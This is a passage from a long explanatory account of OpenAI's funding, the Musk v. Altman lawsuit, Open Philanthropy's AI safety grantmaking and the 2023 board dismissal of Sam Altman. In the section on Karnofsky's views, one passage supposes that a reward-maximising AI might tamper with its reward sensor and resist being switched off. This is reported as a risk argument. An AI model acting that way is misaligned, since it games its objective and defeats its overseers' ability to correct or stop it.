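OpenAI solved its money problem without Musk by creating a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control in March 2019. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. When the news came out, Musk asked Altman to make it clear that Musk had no financial interest in the new company. In October 2022, after reading that OpenAI was worth about $20 billion, Musk texted Altman, "This is a bait and switch".

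### Musk v. Altman

Musk claimed in court that Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves by turning a charity into a business. At a hearing in January 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said a jury would have to decide whether Altman had promised Musk that OpenAI would not become a for-profit (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Won’t Shake Musk’s Fraud Suit Ahead of Trial, Judge Says*, 2026). Musk wanted Altman off the board, an end to OpenAI's for-profit status and hundreds of billions of dollars in damages (Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*). The damages were to go to OpenAI's charitable arm.

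The trial began in Oakland at the end of April. Musk testified that he had wanted a "counterpoint" to Google, which had "all the money, all the computers and all the talent". He said he could have made OpenAI a business like his others but "deliberately chose this, for the public good." The emails only partly support him. He proposed a charity in November 2015 but also suggested an ordinary company that month, and in September 2017 he registered a for-profit corporation as OpenAI's possible successor.

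Brockman testified that the mission had always been his main goal and that Musk had said people "needed to know he was in charge." He also said his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion. Altman told the jury that the founders had started OpenAI partly because they didn't think any one person should control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are." He said that when Musk left, he felt Musk had "abandoned us."

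All three men had a lot to gain from being believed, so their testimony about motives is weaker evidence than the emails. The emails from 2017 support the defendants' claim that Musk wanted control. They also show that two of Altman's closest colleagues doubted his reasons for wanting to lead the company, long before the board dismissed him.

Concern about human extinction was one of the reasons for founding OpenAI, but the judge in Musk's lawsuit against the company kept most discussion of it out of the trial. "We're not going to talk about extinction in this case," she told Musk after he repeatedly brought up the *Terminator* films, according to The A.V. Club's *OpenAI trial judge tells Elon Musk to knock it off*. She also ruled that Stuart Russell, an expert witness whom Musk's lawyers were paying $5,000 an hour, could not discuss extinction or catastrophe (NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows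 Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026)). Russell instead told the jury about discrimination, lost jobs, misinformation and the large advantage that the first company to develop AGI would have.

The limit made legal sense because Musk claimed that a charity had broken its promises, which it could do whether or not AI is dangerous. The judge also saw a difficulty in Musk's position. *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that she told the lawyers he was building his own AI company "in the exact same space" despite the dangers.

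On 18 May the nine jurors took about two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The time limits were three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment (The Free Press Journal). A third claim failed because it depended on one of those two claims (Field (2026)). The jury was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict and dismissed the case.

The verdict form shows that the jurors answered only the questions about timing (The Decoder, 2026), so nobody ruled on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult (Fortune, 2026), and had said there was substantial evidence for the jury's finding. Musk had known about the for-profit arm since March 2019, about five years before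 he sued.

### Was effective altruism involved?

Effective altruism as an organised movement had no visible part in founding OpenAI. The announced donors were Altman, Brockman, Musk, the LinkedIn founder Reid Hoffman, Y Combinator's co-founder Jessica Livingston, Peter Thiel, Amazon's cloud-computing business, the Indian technology company Infosys and Y Combinator's research arm. None was an effective altruist organisation. In his proposals of May and June 2015, Altman did not mention effective altruism, compare AI with other causes or estimate how much good a donation would do.

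The best evidence on the other side is that Altman put Moskovitz, already effective altruism's main funder, on his list of five. But Altman listed him beside Gates and Omidyar, two other technology billionaires known for philanthropy, and gave no reason for choosing any of them. Moskovitz was not among the donors or leaders OpenAI announced in December.

People close to effective altruism had some influence on Altman before the founding, through their comments on his blog posts. The founders also shared the movement's belief that AGI was possible, might come soon and could be catastrophic. They could have got all of these beliefs from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which Altman and Musk had both publicly recommended.

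Reservations about OpenAI within the movement and the rationalist community also suggest that neither planned it. The Future of Life Institute, which had $10 million from Musk, posted OpenAI's announcement on launch day and republished the critical Slate Star Codex essay six days later. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, wrote that people working on AI safety disagreed about openness, and that many were "justifiably afraid" of concentrating the power to create AGI in a few hands. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, a post from the rationalist community, argued that a credible competitor made DeepMind more dangerous than before because DeepMind now had to race.

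The movement's involvement is clearer from 2017, when Open Philanthropy made a large grant to OpenAI. That September, after the for-profit talks had collapsed, Altman spoke to Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and OpenAI. Zilis told Musk that, according to Altman, Open Philanthropy's Holden Karnofsky was "irked by the move to for-profit" and might give more if OpenAI remained a nonprofit. This account is second-hand, and Karnofsky had not made a firm commitment. If the report is right, a leader of the movement was using the prospect of money to defend the nonprofit design that others had chosen for OpenAI less than two years earlier. OpenAI created a for-profit arm eighteen months later.

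## Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna: the movement's largest donors

Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna met in 2009, when she was a reporter for the Wall Street Journal. He had co-founded Facebook with his Harvard roommate, Mark Zuckerberg, and left in 2008 to start Asana, a project-management software company. In December 2010 they became the youngest couple to sign the Giving Pledge, and in 2011, the year effective altruism got its name, they set up a foundation called Good Ventures. It has since given away more than $5 billion, and the couple are by far the largest donors to the movement's causes. "It belongs to the world," Moskovitz said of their fortune in Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Giving in the Light of Reason*.

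### How they found the movement

Moskovitz and Tuna write in *Our Story* that Tuna left her job to run the foundation and approached it like a reporting assignment. She interviewed hundreds of people, most of whom advised the couple to follow their passions. This didn't help, because they had no favourite cause and wanted to know where their money would do the most good.

Effective altruists were already working on that question. Tuna had learned of GiveWell from *The Life You Can Save*, Peter Singer's book about giving to the world's poor, according to the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. Then Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, told the couple about iodine deficiency, a leading cause of intellectual disability that iodised salt easily prevents. They had eaten iodised salt all their lives without thinking about it, and they wondered how many similar problems there were.

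Tuna joined GiveWell's board in April 2011. That December Good Ventures made substantial grants to GiveWell's top charities, and in June 2012 Karnofsky announced that the two organisations would "act as a single team" (dates from the EA Forum's *Cari Tuna*). Their joint project, GiveWell Labs, looked for giving opportunities that didn't meet GiveWell's usual standard of proven, cost-effective programmes. GiveWell Labs became the Open Philanthropy Project in August 2014 and an independent organisation in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). Good Ventures has no staff and relies on Open Philanthropy to find and recommend grants.

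The couple came to the movement through its methods for choosing charities. They were already thinking about catastrophes when they decided to give their money away. Cha (2014) reports in *Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz* that they thought of an asteroid hitting the Earth. But they had no fixed interest in AGI. In 2015 Tuna said, "we don't think there is an objectively best cause" (Chronicle of Philanthropy, *Wringing the Most Good Out of a Facebook Fortune*). When Altman put Moskovitz on his proposed board for OpenAI that June, Open Philanthropy had not yet made AI a major priority.

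### How Karnofsky changed his mind

Open Philanthropy took up AI largely because Karnofsky, who had severely criticised Yudkowsky's institute in 2012, came to think he had been wrong about the danger. He described the change in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, which Open Philanthropy published in 2016.

He first heard the argument in 2007 from people who later joined the movement. He accepted from the start that very powerful AI was possible and that nothing guaranteed it would share human values. But almost nobody with relevant expertise agreed with MIRI, which put him off. He assumed that the experts had strong counterarguments and hadn't bothered to publish them.

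By 2012 Karnofsky thought he knew the counterargument. MIRI expected advanced AI to be an "agent", which pursues a goal by acting in the world. He thought it might instead be a "tool", which works out an answer and leaves people to act on it. None of the MIRI supporters he spoke to could explain to his satisfaction why agents were likely, and friends in technical jobs found the idea of a tool natural.

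In 2013 Karnofsky moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked in AI. Most of their colleagues had no particular reason for dismissing the danger, but were uninterested in it or afraid of seeming unserious. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. Karnofsky thought its message was much like MIRI's, only clearer, and expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. But Stuart Russell agreed there was a problem, and the published criticisms seemed weak. No AI researcher used the tool argument. Friends in the field told Karnofsky that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues.

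Reports from the Future of Life Institute's conference in January 2015 convinced him that the experts had no secret rebuttal. The tool argument also looked weaker, because researchers were excited about reinforcement learning, a technique that might make agents easier to build than tools. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to earn rewards.

If experts have never examined an argument, their silence is not evidence for or against it. Karnofsky relied partly on his trust in the people who made the argument. As he came to think better of effective altruists, he became more inclined to believe they had reasoned carefully about AI. But one of his main reasons for thinking better of them was that they had noticed AI early. This is somewhat circular, and in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), Karnofsky acknowledges that his changes of mind had partly driven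 one another.

Karnofsky also shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had helped choose the movement's name, though Karnofsky considered his social circle a minor influence. He had known some of these people since 2007 but resisted their views on AI for about seven years, and he changed his mind after a prediction of his own turned out to be wrong. This makes it less likely that he was just slowly adopting his friends' opinions.

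### The case for making AI a priority

In the spring of 2016 Karnofsky argued publicly that AI should become one of Open Philanthropy's main causes. He wrote about "transformative AI" rather than AGI. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky 2016) defines transformative AI as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He then applied the usual tests of importance, neglectedness and tractability in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

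On importance, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more, and was much more confident that it was at least 1%. He expected AI to do more good than harm, but thought that terrorists or authoritarian governments could misuse it and that a system pursuing the wrong goal could cause a terrible accident. He gave the example of a program that learns to maximise a reward, as DeepMind's Atari player does with its score. A more capable program might tamper with the sensor that reports its reward and then try to avoid being switched off. His rough impression was that a catastrophic accident was not very likely, because people would take precautions, but he thought the stakes were high enough for the risk to matter anyway.

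Karnofsky had been less sure that the problem was neglected. In 2015 he worried that Musk's $10 million and the publicity around Bostrom's book had left little for another donor to do. After Open Philanthropy surveyed the field, he decided there was still plenty to do. Only a few organisations worked on the danger, most of them with ties to effective altruism, and university departments gave AI researchers little incentive to work on it. Musk had turned his attention to OpenAI, and Karnofsky knew of no other private funder on that scale.

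His biggest reservation was tractability. If transformative AI was decades away, researchers in 2016 might be studying the wrong kind of machine. He had once given this objection a lot of weight, but it matters much less if the technology arrives within twenty years, the case in which the research would be most urgent. He had also found technical problems that seemed worth studying whenever the technology arrived, and he thought philanthropists were well placed to support a young field for many years before it produced anything.

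He was asking mainly for senior staff's time, since he wasn't yet sure there were large grants to make. He also warned that a funder could easily do harm, for example by encouraging alarmist news coverage that led to bad regulation.

### The donors and their staff

Karnofsky wrote that his change of view was a major factor in Open Philanthropy's decision to work on AI. But he couldn't spend the money alone, and both he and Tuna approved the more than $100 million in grants that Open Philanthropy recommended in 2016.

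Tuna approved AI grants without sharing Moskovitz's sense of urgency. "I didn't fully feel the urgency the way they did," she said of her staff in *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, a 2026 Stanford PACS interview. For most of her time as a philanthropist, her main concern was global health, which felt tangible to her. She changed her mind because she watched AI improve year after year and trusted the colleagues who knew the subject best, not because of any single argument.

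It is harder to tell when Moskovitz became convinced. In June 2024, when he was cutting other causes, he wrote that he felt "more than fully occupied with AI Safety," so by then the priority was clearly his own as well as his staff's.

This makes the couple unusual among the technology investors who worry about AGI. Tallinn and Musk already feared it when they began giving money to reduce the risk, whereas Tuna hired people to find the best causes, and they persuaded her that AGI was a risk.

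### From $1.2 million to $1 billion

In 2015 Open Philanthropy gave $1.2 million to the Future of Life Institute's research programme, out of less than $20 million it recommended for all causes. Its AI safety commitments in 2024 were 140 times the size of that grant.

Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives recent figures for AI safety, security and training people to work in the field. Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that total giving rose by more than 50% in 2025 to over $1 billion, which puts the 2024 total at roughly $650 million.

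| Year | AI safety | All causes | AI safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | about $650 million | about a quarter |
| 2025 | $351 million | over $1 billion | about a third |
| 2026 | over $1 billion expected | not yet known | probably more than half |

The last estimate depends on funding for other causes not growing too quickly. Those causes received about $650 million in 2025, and their funding would need to grow by more than half to match AI safety's in 2026. This is possible, because Coefficient Giving is also expanding its work on global health, farm animals and biosecurity. It has set aside $175 million in 2026 for charities that GiveWell recommends.

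An outside analysis quoted by the Longterm Wiki counted only $336 million for AI safety from 2017 to 2024, or 12% of all giving. By Coefficient Giving's figures, half of that amount would have been given in 2024 alone. The outside count probably missed some grants or used a narrower definition, but either way the share has risen steeply.

Coefficient Giving cites two reasons for the increase. Its staff think transformative AI may arrive within a few years. They also expect a wave of new donations, and want organisations to be large enough to use the money well. In August 2026 alone they committed $352 million. Their largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation where Geoffrey Irving leads alignment research. Redwood Research, whose chief scientist helped investigate the break-in at Hugging Face, is to get more than $70 million over two years.

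The organisation has also loosened its controls. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. Twelve days after first speaking with the grantmakers, the Fields Medal-winning mathematician Jacob Tsimerman got $10 million to start an institute that will encourage mathematicians to work on AI safety. If AGI is a few years away, slow decisions could waste the time that matters most. But quick decisions give staff less chance to notice a bad grant, and results in AI safety are so hard to measure that the mistake may go unnoticed later.

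### Fellows in Washington

Some of the money has paid people to work on AI policy. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023), a Politico investigation, reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Some were already involved in negotiations over how Congress would regulate AI. Critics feared that the fellows' interest in catastrophic risks would distract Congress from rules on present harms and so benefit the leading AI companies.

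Open Philanthropy had made a grant to OpenAI, and Moskovitz had a stake in Anthropic. He transferred the stake to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

Open Philanthropy had publicly advertised for applicants, explaining that from 2022 it would pay for fellowships in government offices and think tanks, mainly on AI and biotechnology. So Lazzaro (2023), summarising the investigation for Fortune, put it too strongly in writing that the organisation was "covertly wielding influence". Still, the advertisement doesn't mean that everyone who later negotiated with a fellow knew who was paying.

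By 2023 a separate organisation, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, was running the fellowships. Open Philanthropy had given it $2.9 million to get started, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Mike Levine, an Open Philanthropy spokesman, said his organisation "did not play an active role in screening, training, or placement of fellows" (quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation). However, Horizon's founders had begun the programme as consultants to Open Philanthropy, and a funder can influence a programme by choosing who runs it, without selecting each fellow.

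Horizon's fellows worked in the departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security, and for the House and Senate committees that handle much of AI policy. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which recommends the programme to donors, reports that everyone who had completed it stayed in policy or public service. Supporters can cite this record as proof that the programme brings expertise into government, though critics can also use it to argue that the donors' influence lasts.

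The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* later extended the charge to the White House. Ben Buchanan, who had advised Biden on AI, replied that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff." He pointed out that he was hired under a law that both Biden and Trump had used to bring AI experts into government.

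The couple's money plainly bought access for people who took AGI seriously, but it is less clear that the AI companies gained from this. In *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, Matsakis (2023) found that some of the groups Moskovitz and others funded wanted limits on developing advanced models. That would be an odd thing to fund in order to help OpenAI and Anthropic, although strict rules can also hold back their smaller competitors. Evidence that donors paid the fellows' salaries also doesn't show whether the fellows changed any law or order.

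### What Moskovitz stopped funding

In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would drop several "sub-causes", amounting to less than 5% of its annual grants, and would not take on new causes for the time being. Its leaders had expanded too fast and were overextended. The statement said that Good Ventures, not Open Philanthropy's staff, had made the decision, and that the decision didn't reflect the value of the work.

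Effective altruists argued about the cuts at length on their forum, in a thread titled *An update from Good Ventures*. One participant listed the areas known to be losing funding, including wild animals, invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, and digital minds (whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally). The cuts also affected the rationalist community. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, said Open Philanthropy could no longer fund it, even though it worked on AI safety.

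Moskovitz called "PR risk" too narrow an explanation, though many readers thought he was protecting his reputation. He did worry that research on digital minds would make people think the danger from AI depended on machines becoming conscious, as in the *Terminator* films. But each cause also took up his attention, caused him stress and used up his political influence, and he felt responsible for the effects of his spending. In another comment, he wrote that he was tired of seeing someone he loathed given a stage, "only to discover I paid for the platform."

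Moskovitz had initially tried to be more selective, but he couldn't tell from his first impression of a grant whether he would regret it. He no longer trusted Open Philanthropy's judgement enough to leave the decisions to its staff. He wrote that he didn't want to be responsible for the rationalist community any more, "even if it seems to have positive EV" (expected value).

This departs from the movement's method, under which positive expected value is a reason to give. It is consistent with Moskovitz's essay *Works in Progress*, written after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. In it, he called utilitarianism "an intellectual North Star" but thought that duties, such as obeying the law, should limit how people follow it.

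Habryka replied that Good Ventures was blacklisting people for their methods and associations instead of judging whether their work reduced the risk from AI. He added that strange ideas had drawn donors such as Tallinn to the cause. Yudkowsky's essays, which were among the strangest writing in the field, did persuade Tallinn, but that was before Good Ventures existed, so the couple's money played no part.

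By 2026 Moskovitz had at least partly relented, and he gave Lightcone far more than Tallinn did in that year's Survival and Flourishing Fund round.

### Depending on one couple

Although the cut was less than 5%, some of the affected areas had few other donors and no obvious replacement for the lost money. Another foundation, the Navigation Fund, agreed to support Rethink Priorities' research on insect welfare through 2026, but some of Rethink's other projects on invertebrates and wild animals had no secure funding.

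When a movement depends on one couple, people whose grants are safe also have a reason to avoid anything the couple might dislike. Habryka thought this was happening even among Open Philanthropy's staff. Moskovitz accepted that his decisions had had "a chilling effect", but said he hadn't intended it.

Habryka also complained that Open Philanthropy had discouraged him from working on the Survival and Flourishing Fund and on Lightspeed Grants, a similar project meant to help more donors give. Moskovitz was sorry about this and accepted much of the responsibility. He agreed that having Good Ventures as the only large funder was causing problems. Moskovitz had thought the movement was gaining more large donors when FTX's founder began giving, but FTX collapsed in November 2022.

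A commenter in the same discussion pointed out that a single cautious funder can refuse projects that would embarrass everyone, whereas FTX's money had gone quickly to some that made the movement look bad. But relying on one funder also makes other people's research depend on what two donors are comfortable with. Moskovitz didn't want that power. He wrote that he would happily leave Open Philanthropy's board, and that he seemed powerful only because grantees had nowhere else to go.

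Open Philanthropy had meanwhile begun looking for other donors, and in November 2025 it changed its name to Coefficient Giving, after the mathematical term for a multiplier. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) explains that many people thought Open Philanthropy was simply the couple's foundation, and others confused it with better-known organisations. The word "Open" in the old name had also referred partly to a level of transparency it had since given up; in its early years, it published notes on nearly every conversation with an expert. Under the new name, each of its programmes became a fund that other donors could join.

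Outside donors gave over $100 million through the organisation in 2024, according to Coefficient Giving (2025), and over $200 million in 2025. But the Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that most of this money went to global health, so it has done little to make AI safety less dependent on the couple. Other AI safety funders are growing. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* reports that Longview Philanthropy directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice its 2024 figure, and that Macroscopic Ventures plans to donate $100 million in 2026. Coefficient Giving expects to commit ten times as much as Macroscopic.

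### Whether they are effective altruists

In *Our Story*, Moskovitz and Tuna write about "radical empathy" and helping others as much as they can. They don't mention effective altruism, and neither do the two announcements of the new name. The old name didn't mention it either, and Coefficient Giving still chooses causes by importance, neglectedness and tractability. Even so, a donor might well prefer to avoid the movement's name after FTX.

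The couple have been closer to the movement in other settings. Tuna appeared on stage with William MacAskill at Effective Altruism Global in 2016, and the Washington Examiner reports that Moskovitz has publicly identified with effective altruism. In 2024 he wrote on the forum that he wanted "the general EA project" to succeed, but he also complained of attacks from "EAs", as though he were not one of them. He said he couldn't control which norms the community chose, only "whether I fuel it."

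Moskovitz sounds like a member who has fallen out with part of the group. Judging by their actions, he and Tuna are both effective altruists. They compare causes and fund malaria nets, better conditions for farm animals, and AI safety. For years they let grantmakers who use the movement's methods make most of the choices. Moskovitz has taken back some of that control and used it to concentrate on fewer causes. He thought AI safety was the one that deserved more of his attention.

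Effective altruism also changed what Moskovitz and Tuna did about AGI. They would probably have become major philanthropists without it, since they had promised to give away most of their fortune before the movement had a name. But they seem unlikely to have started funding AI safety research in 2015 without a recommendation from Karnofsky and his colleagues, since Tuna's own interest was in global health.

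## Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI and the dismissal of Altman in 2023

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI, and Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. His seat later went to Helen Toner, who had worked for Open Philanthropy. In November 2023 she and three other directors dismissed Sam Altman, and many people in Silicon Valley blamed effective altruism. Altman was back in charge within five days.

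### What the $30 million was for

OpenAI had asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy replied with a broader proposal of $10 million a year for three years. Open Philanthropy expected the money itself to do some good, but its case for the grant, set out in *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership." It received no shares in OpenAI. Karnofsky and one other director would oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for basic research, policy analysis and research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

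Open Philanthropy wanted to be close to a laboratory that employed leading researchers and was openly trying to build transformative AI, and it thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted best. It reasoned that if the technology arrived within twenty years, such a laboratory would probably affect the outcome far more than a group that worked only on reducing risk. This was an expected-value argument, and Open Philanthropy acknowledged that it was spending a lot on a small chance of a very large effect.

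Open Philanthropy had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on spreading AI widely, and cited "Should AI Be Open?", the essay that had reached Musk. By 2017 OpenAI had said it expected to keep some technology private for safety, and Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear disagreement.

The write-up also disclosed personal ties. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were researchers at OpenAI, technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and Karnofsky's housemates. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela. Open Philanthropy had relied largely on its technical advisers when it judged OpenAI to be one of the two best candidates. Amodei and Christiano were hardly neutral, since they worked there, though they were right about OpenAI's importance.

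### Whether the grant was a good bet

The board seat that came with the grant was cheap for the power it carried. OpenAI was still a pure nonprofit, so its directors answered to no shareholders and could dismiss its chief executive. The grant was less than 3% of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026.

Critics objected within weeks. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) wrote that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that if $30 million meant little to OpenAI, the company must have wanted the endorsement of a funder known for its concern about AI risk. That endorsement could help OpenAI recruit people who might otherwise have worried that it was speeding up a dangerous race.

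The money probably mattered more to OpenAI than outsiders could tell. OpenAI had announced $1 billion in commitments, but Musk, its main funder, was giving only about $20 million a year, and he withheld a payment five months after the grant. This gave Karnofsky more leverage than Hoffman thought. It also weakens the argument that the grant did nothing to speed OpenAI up.

One of the grant's defenders, who had reviewed messages from 2016 and questioned Karnofsky, thought that without the grant OpenAI would most likely have turned to investors sooner. On this view, Open Philanthropy may even have slowed the company down. The same person suggested that OpenAI could have drawn on its original donors' pledges, including Musk's. That looks doubtful now that the court documents are public. Critics replied that without the grant OpenAI might have had to accept worse terms from investors, or run fewer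 experiments before it had impressive results to show them.

It is also hard to tell what Karnofsky achieved on the board. Open Philanthropy had planned to ask whether the partnership made "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities", but much of what happened is confidential, so outsiders can't check. His supporters say he got OpenAI's leaders to spend more time on safety and governance. According to a second-hand report, the seat also led to improvements that a non-disclosure agreement kept secret. The public evidence is less encouraging. OpenAI created its for-profit arm two years into the grant, although Karnofsky had reportedly been unhappy about an earlier plan for one.

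Given what Open Philanthropy knew in 2017, the grant was reasonable. The seat on OpenAI's board was valuable mainly because the board could overrule management, and nobody knew whether that would work in practice.

### The directors' links to the movement

Karnofsky married Daniela Amodei, who helped found Anthropic with her brother in 2021. He gave up his seat on OpenAI's board, citing a potential conflict of interest, and reportedly recommended Toner as his replacement.

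By November 2023 the board had six members: Altman, Greg Brockman and the four who dismissed Altman.

| Director | Main job | Link to effective altruism |
|---|---|---|
| Helen Toner | Director of strategy at a Georgetown University think tank | Had worked at Open Philanthropy, which funded the think tank, and at other organisations linked to the movement |
| Tasha McCauley | Scientist at RAND, a research organisation | Sat on the board of Effective Ventures, one of the movement's most important institutions |
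| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora | Had worked with Dustin Moskovitz at Facebook and sat on the board of his company Asana |
| Ilya Sutskever | OpenAI's chief scientist | Shared some of the movement's views on AI |

Semafor said that Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo had "deep ties" to effective altruism. This is fair for Toner and for McCauley, whom William MacAskill had named among the movement's "senior figures". Both sat on the board of the Centre for the Governance of AI, another organisation linked to the movement. The case for D'Angelo is much weaker. He had voiced similar concerns about AI, but his ties were to Moskovitz, whose software company he helped to run, and that doesn't show he shared Moskovitz's views on charity.

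OpenAI had told a journalist that September that "none of our board members are effective altruists." The directors may not have called themselves effective altruists, but McCauley was helping to govern one of the movement's main institutions.

Toner and McCauley could not have dismissed Altman by themselves. A majority of six is four, so they needed both D'Angelo and Sutskever.

### The events of November 2023

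In sworn testimony for Musk's lawsuit, published as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. It had not seemed feasible while most of the board was friendly with Altman, but several directors then left in quick succession.

In October 2023 Toner published a paper that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. He thought this was close to "obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director, and at one point he supported removing her.

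Sutskever also told the independent directors (Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo) about his concerns with Altman. One or more of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked him for supporting screenshots. Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo, which began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of undermining his executives and turning them against each other. He sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He didn't send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the board's discussions "disappear".

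On Friday 17 November the board dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as a director. The board's public explanation was that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications" with it (O'Brien (2023)). Altman later testified that he told the directors this was "a terrible way to execute it", and that they said it was too late to stop (Lopatto (2026)). Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, briefly took over as chief executive.

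That weekend the directors discussed merging with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever opposed the idea and recalled that Toner was the most supportive. He didn't know which side approached the other first. Toner testified that the merger was "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options" (Field and Lopatto, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). The talks were very short, and Sutskever believed they ended because of practical obstacles Anthropic raised.

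OpenAI's executives warned the board that the company would collapse without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. By Sutskever's account, Toner answered that a collapse would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever disagreed in this case, though he could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree.

Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to resign and follow Altman to a new team at Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Sutskever hadn't expected employees to "feel strongly either way". He signed their letter calling for Altman's return, and later said he was trying to save the company.

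On 21 November the board agreed to take Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats, while D'Angelo stayed and two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, joined him.

The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman but little power to keep him out. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computers and could hire its staff. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, described Microsoft that week as "below them, above them, around them." He testified that he meant the remark to reassure customers. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) reports that Shivon Zilis, who had left OpenAI's board earlier that year, found it "terrifying".

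### A dispute about honesty

One popular explanation was that effective altruists had dismissed Altman to slow AI down. The Wall Street Journal ran a headline saying that the firing "Showed the Influence of Effective Altruism".

A board could dismiss a chief executive for building AI too quickly, or because the directors could not believe what he told them. Even directors who wanted AGI as soon as possible might remove someone they thought was lying to them.

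Toner has consistently said that the board dismissed Altman over his honesty. In a 2024 interview she accused him of withholding information from the board, misrepresenting events and "in some cases outright lying" (Fortune (2024)). She said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund, even though he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in the company. She alleged that after her paper came out, he lied to other directors to get her off the board.

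Toner gave much the same account in her testimony for the 2026 trial. She said the board dismissed Altman because of a "pattern of behavior" that included resisting its oversight, rather than any single act (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). McCauley described "a culture of lying" that had spread from Altman to others in the company. Zilis confirmed that the whole board had been extremely concerned about the lack of notice before ChatGPT's release. She works for Musk and is the mother of four of his children, so she is not a neutral witness, but on this point she agrees with Toner.

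The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the dismissal. The firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, it found that the dismissal resulted from a loss of trust, not from concerns about product safety, security or "the pace of development." It also found that the old board had acted within its powers and had accurately stated its reasons. But it concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal" and that the directors had acted hastily, without a full inquiry or a chance for him to respond.

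After its new directors had decided to keep Altman, OpenAI published only the summary, which didn't describe what he had done to lose the board's trust. Zilis said she was most worried that the firm had not told the public what really happened. According to both the summary and Toner, the dispute was not about speed, though their accounts have little else in common. Toner might also have won more sympathy from people worried about AI if she had said she was trying to slow it down.

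Some of the alleged lies, however, concerned safety. Murati testified that Altman had falsely told her OpenAI's legal department did not think a new model needed to go before the company's safety board (Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). If she is right, a safety-minded director had reason to distrust Altman even if they were happy with the pace of OpenAI's research, because directors can't judge whether a company is moving too fast if they don't know which checks it has skipped.

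The board's evidence was weaker in November 2023 than it is now. Most or all of Sutskever's screenshots came from Murati, and he didn't check her claims with the other people involved. When a lawyer asked why, he answered, "It didn't occur to me." He said the episode had taught him "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge."

Murati has since made some of the claims under oath herself, testifying that Altman was "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Yet she had wanted him to remain chief executive and did not trust the board's process. Field (2026) found in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* that her evidence mostly confused her own story. But someone could believe both that a chief executive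 deceives his colleagues and that sacking him overnight will wreck the company.

Altman denied the main accusation, telling the court, "I was not trying to deceive the board." He blamed "misunderstandings" (ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*). The jury ruled only on whether Musk had sued in time, so it did not decide whom to believe.

### What effective altruism contributed

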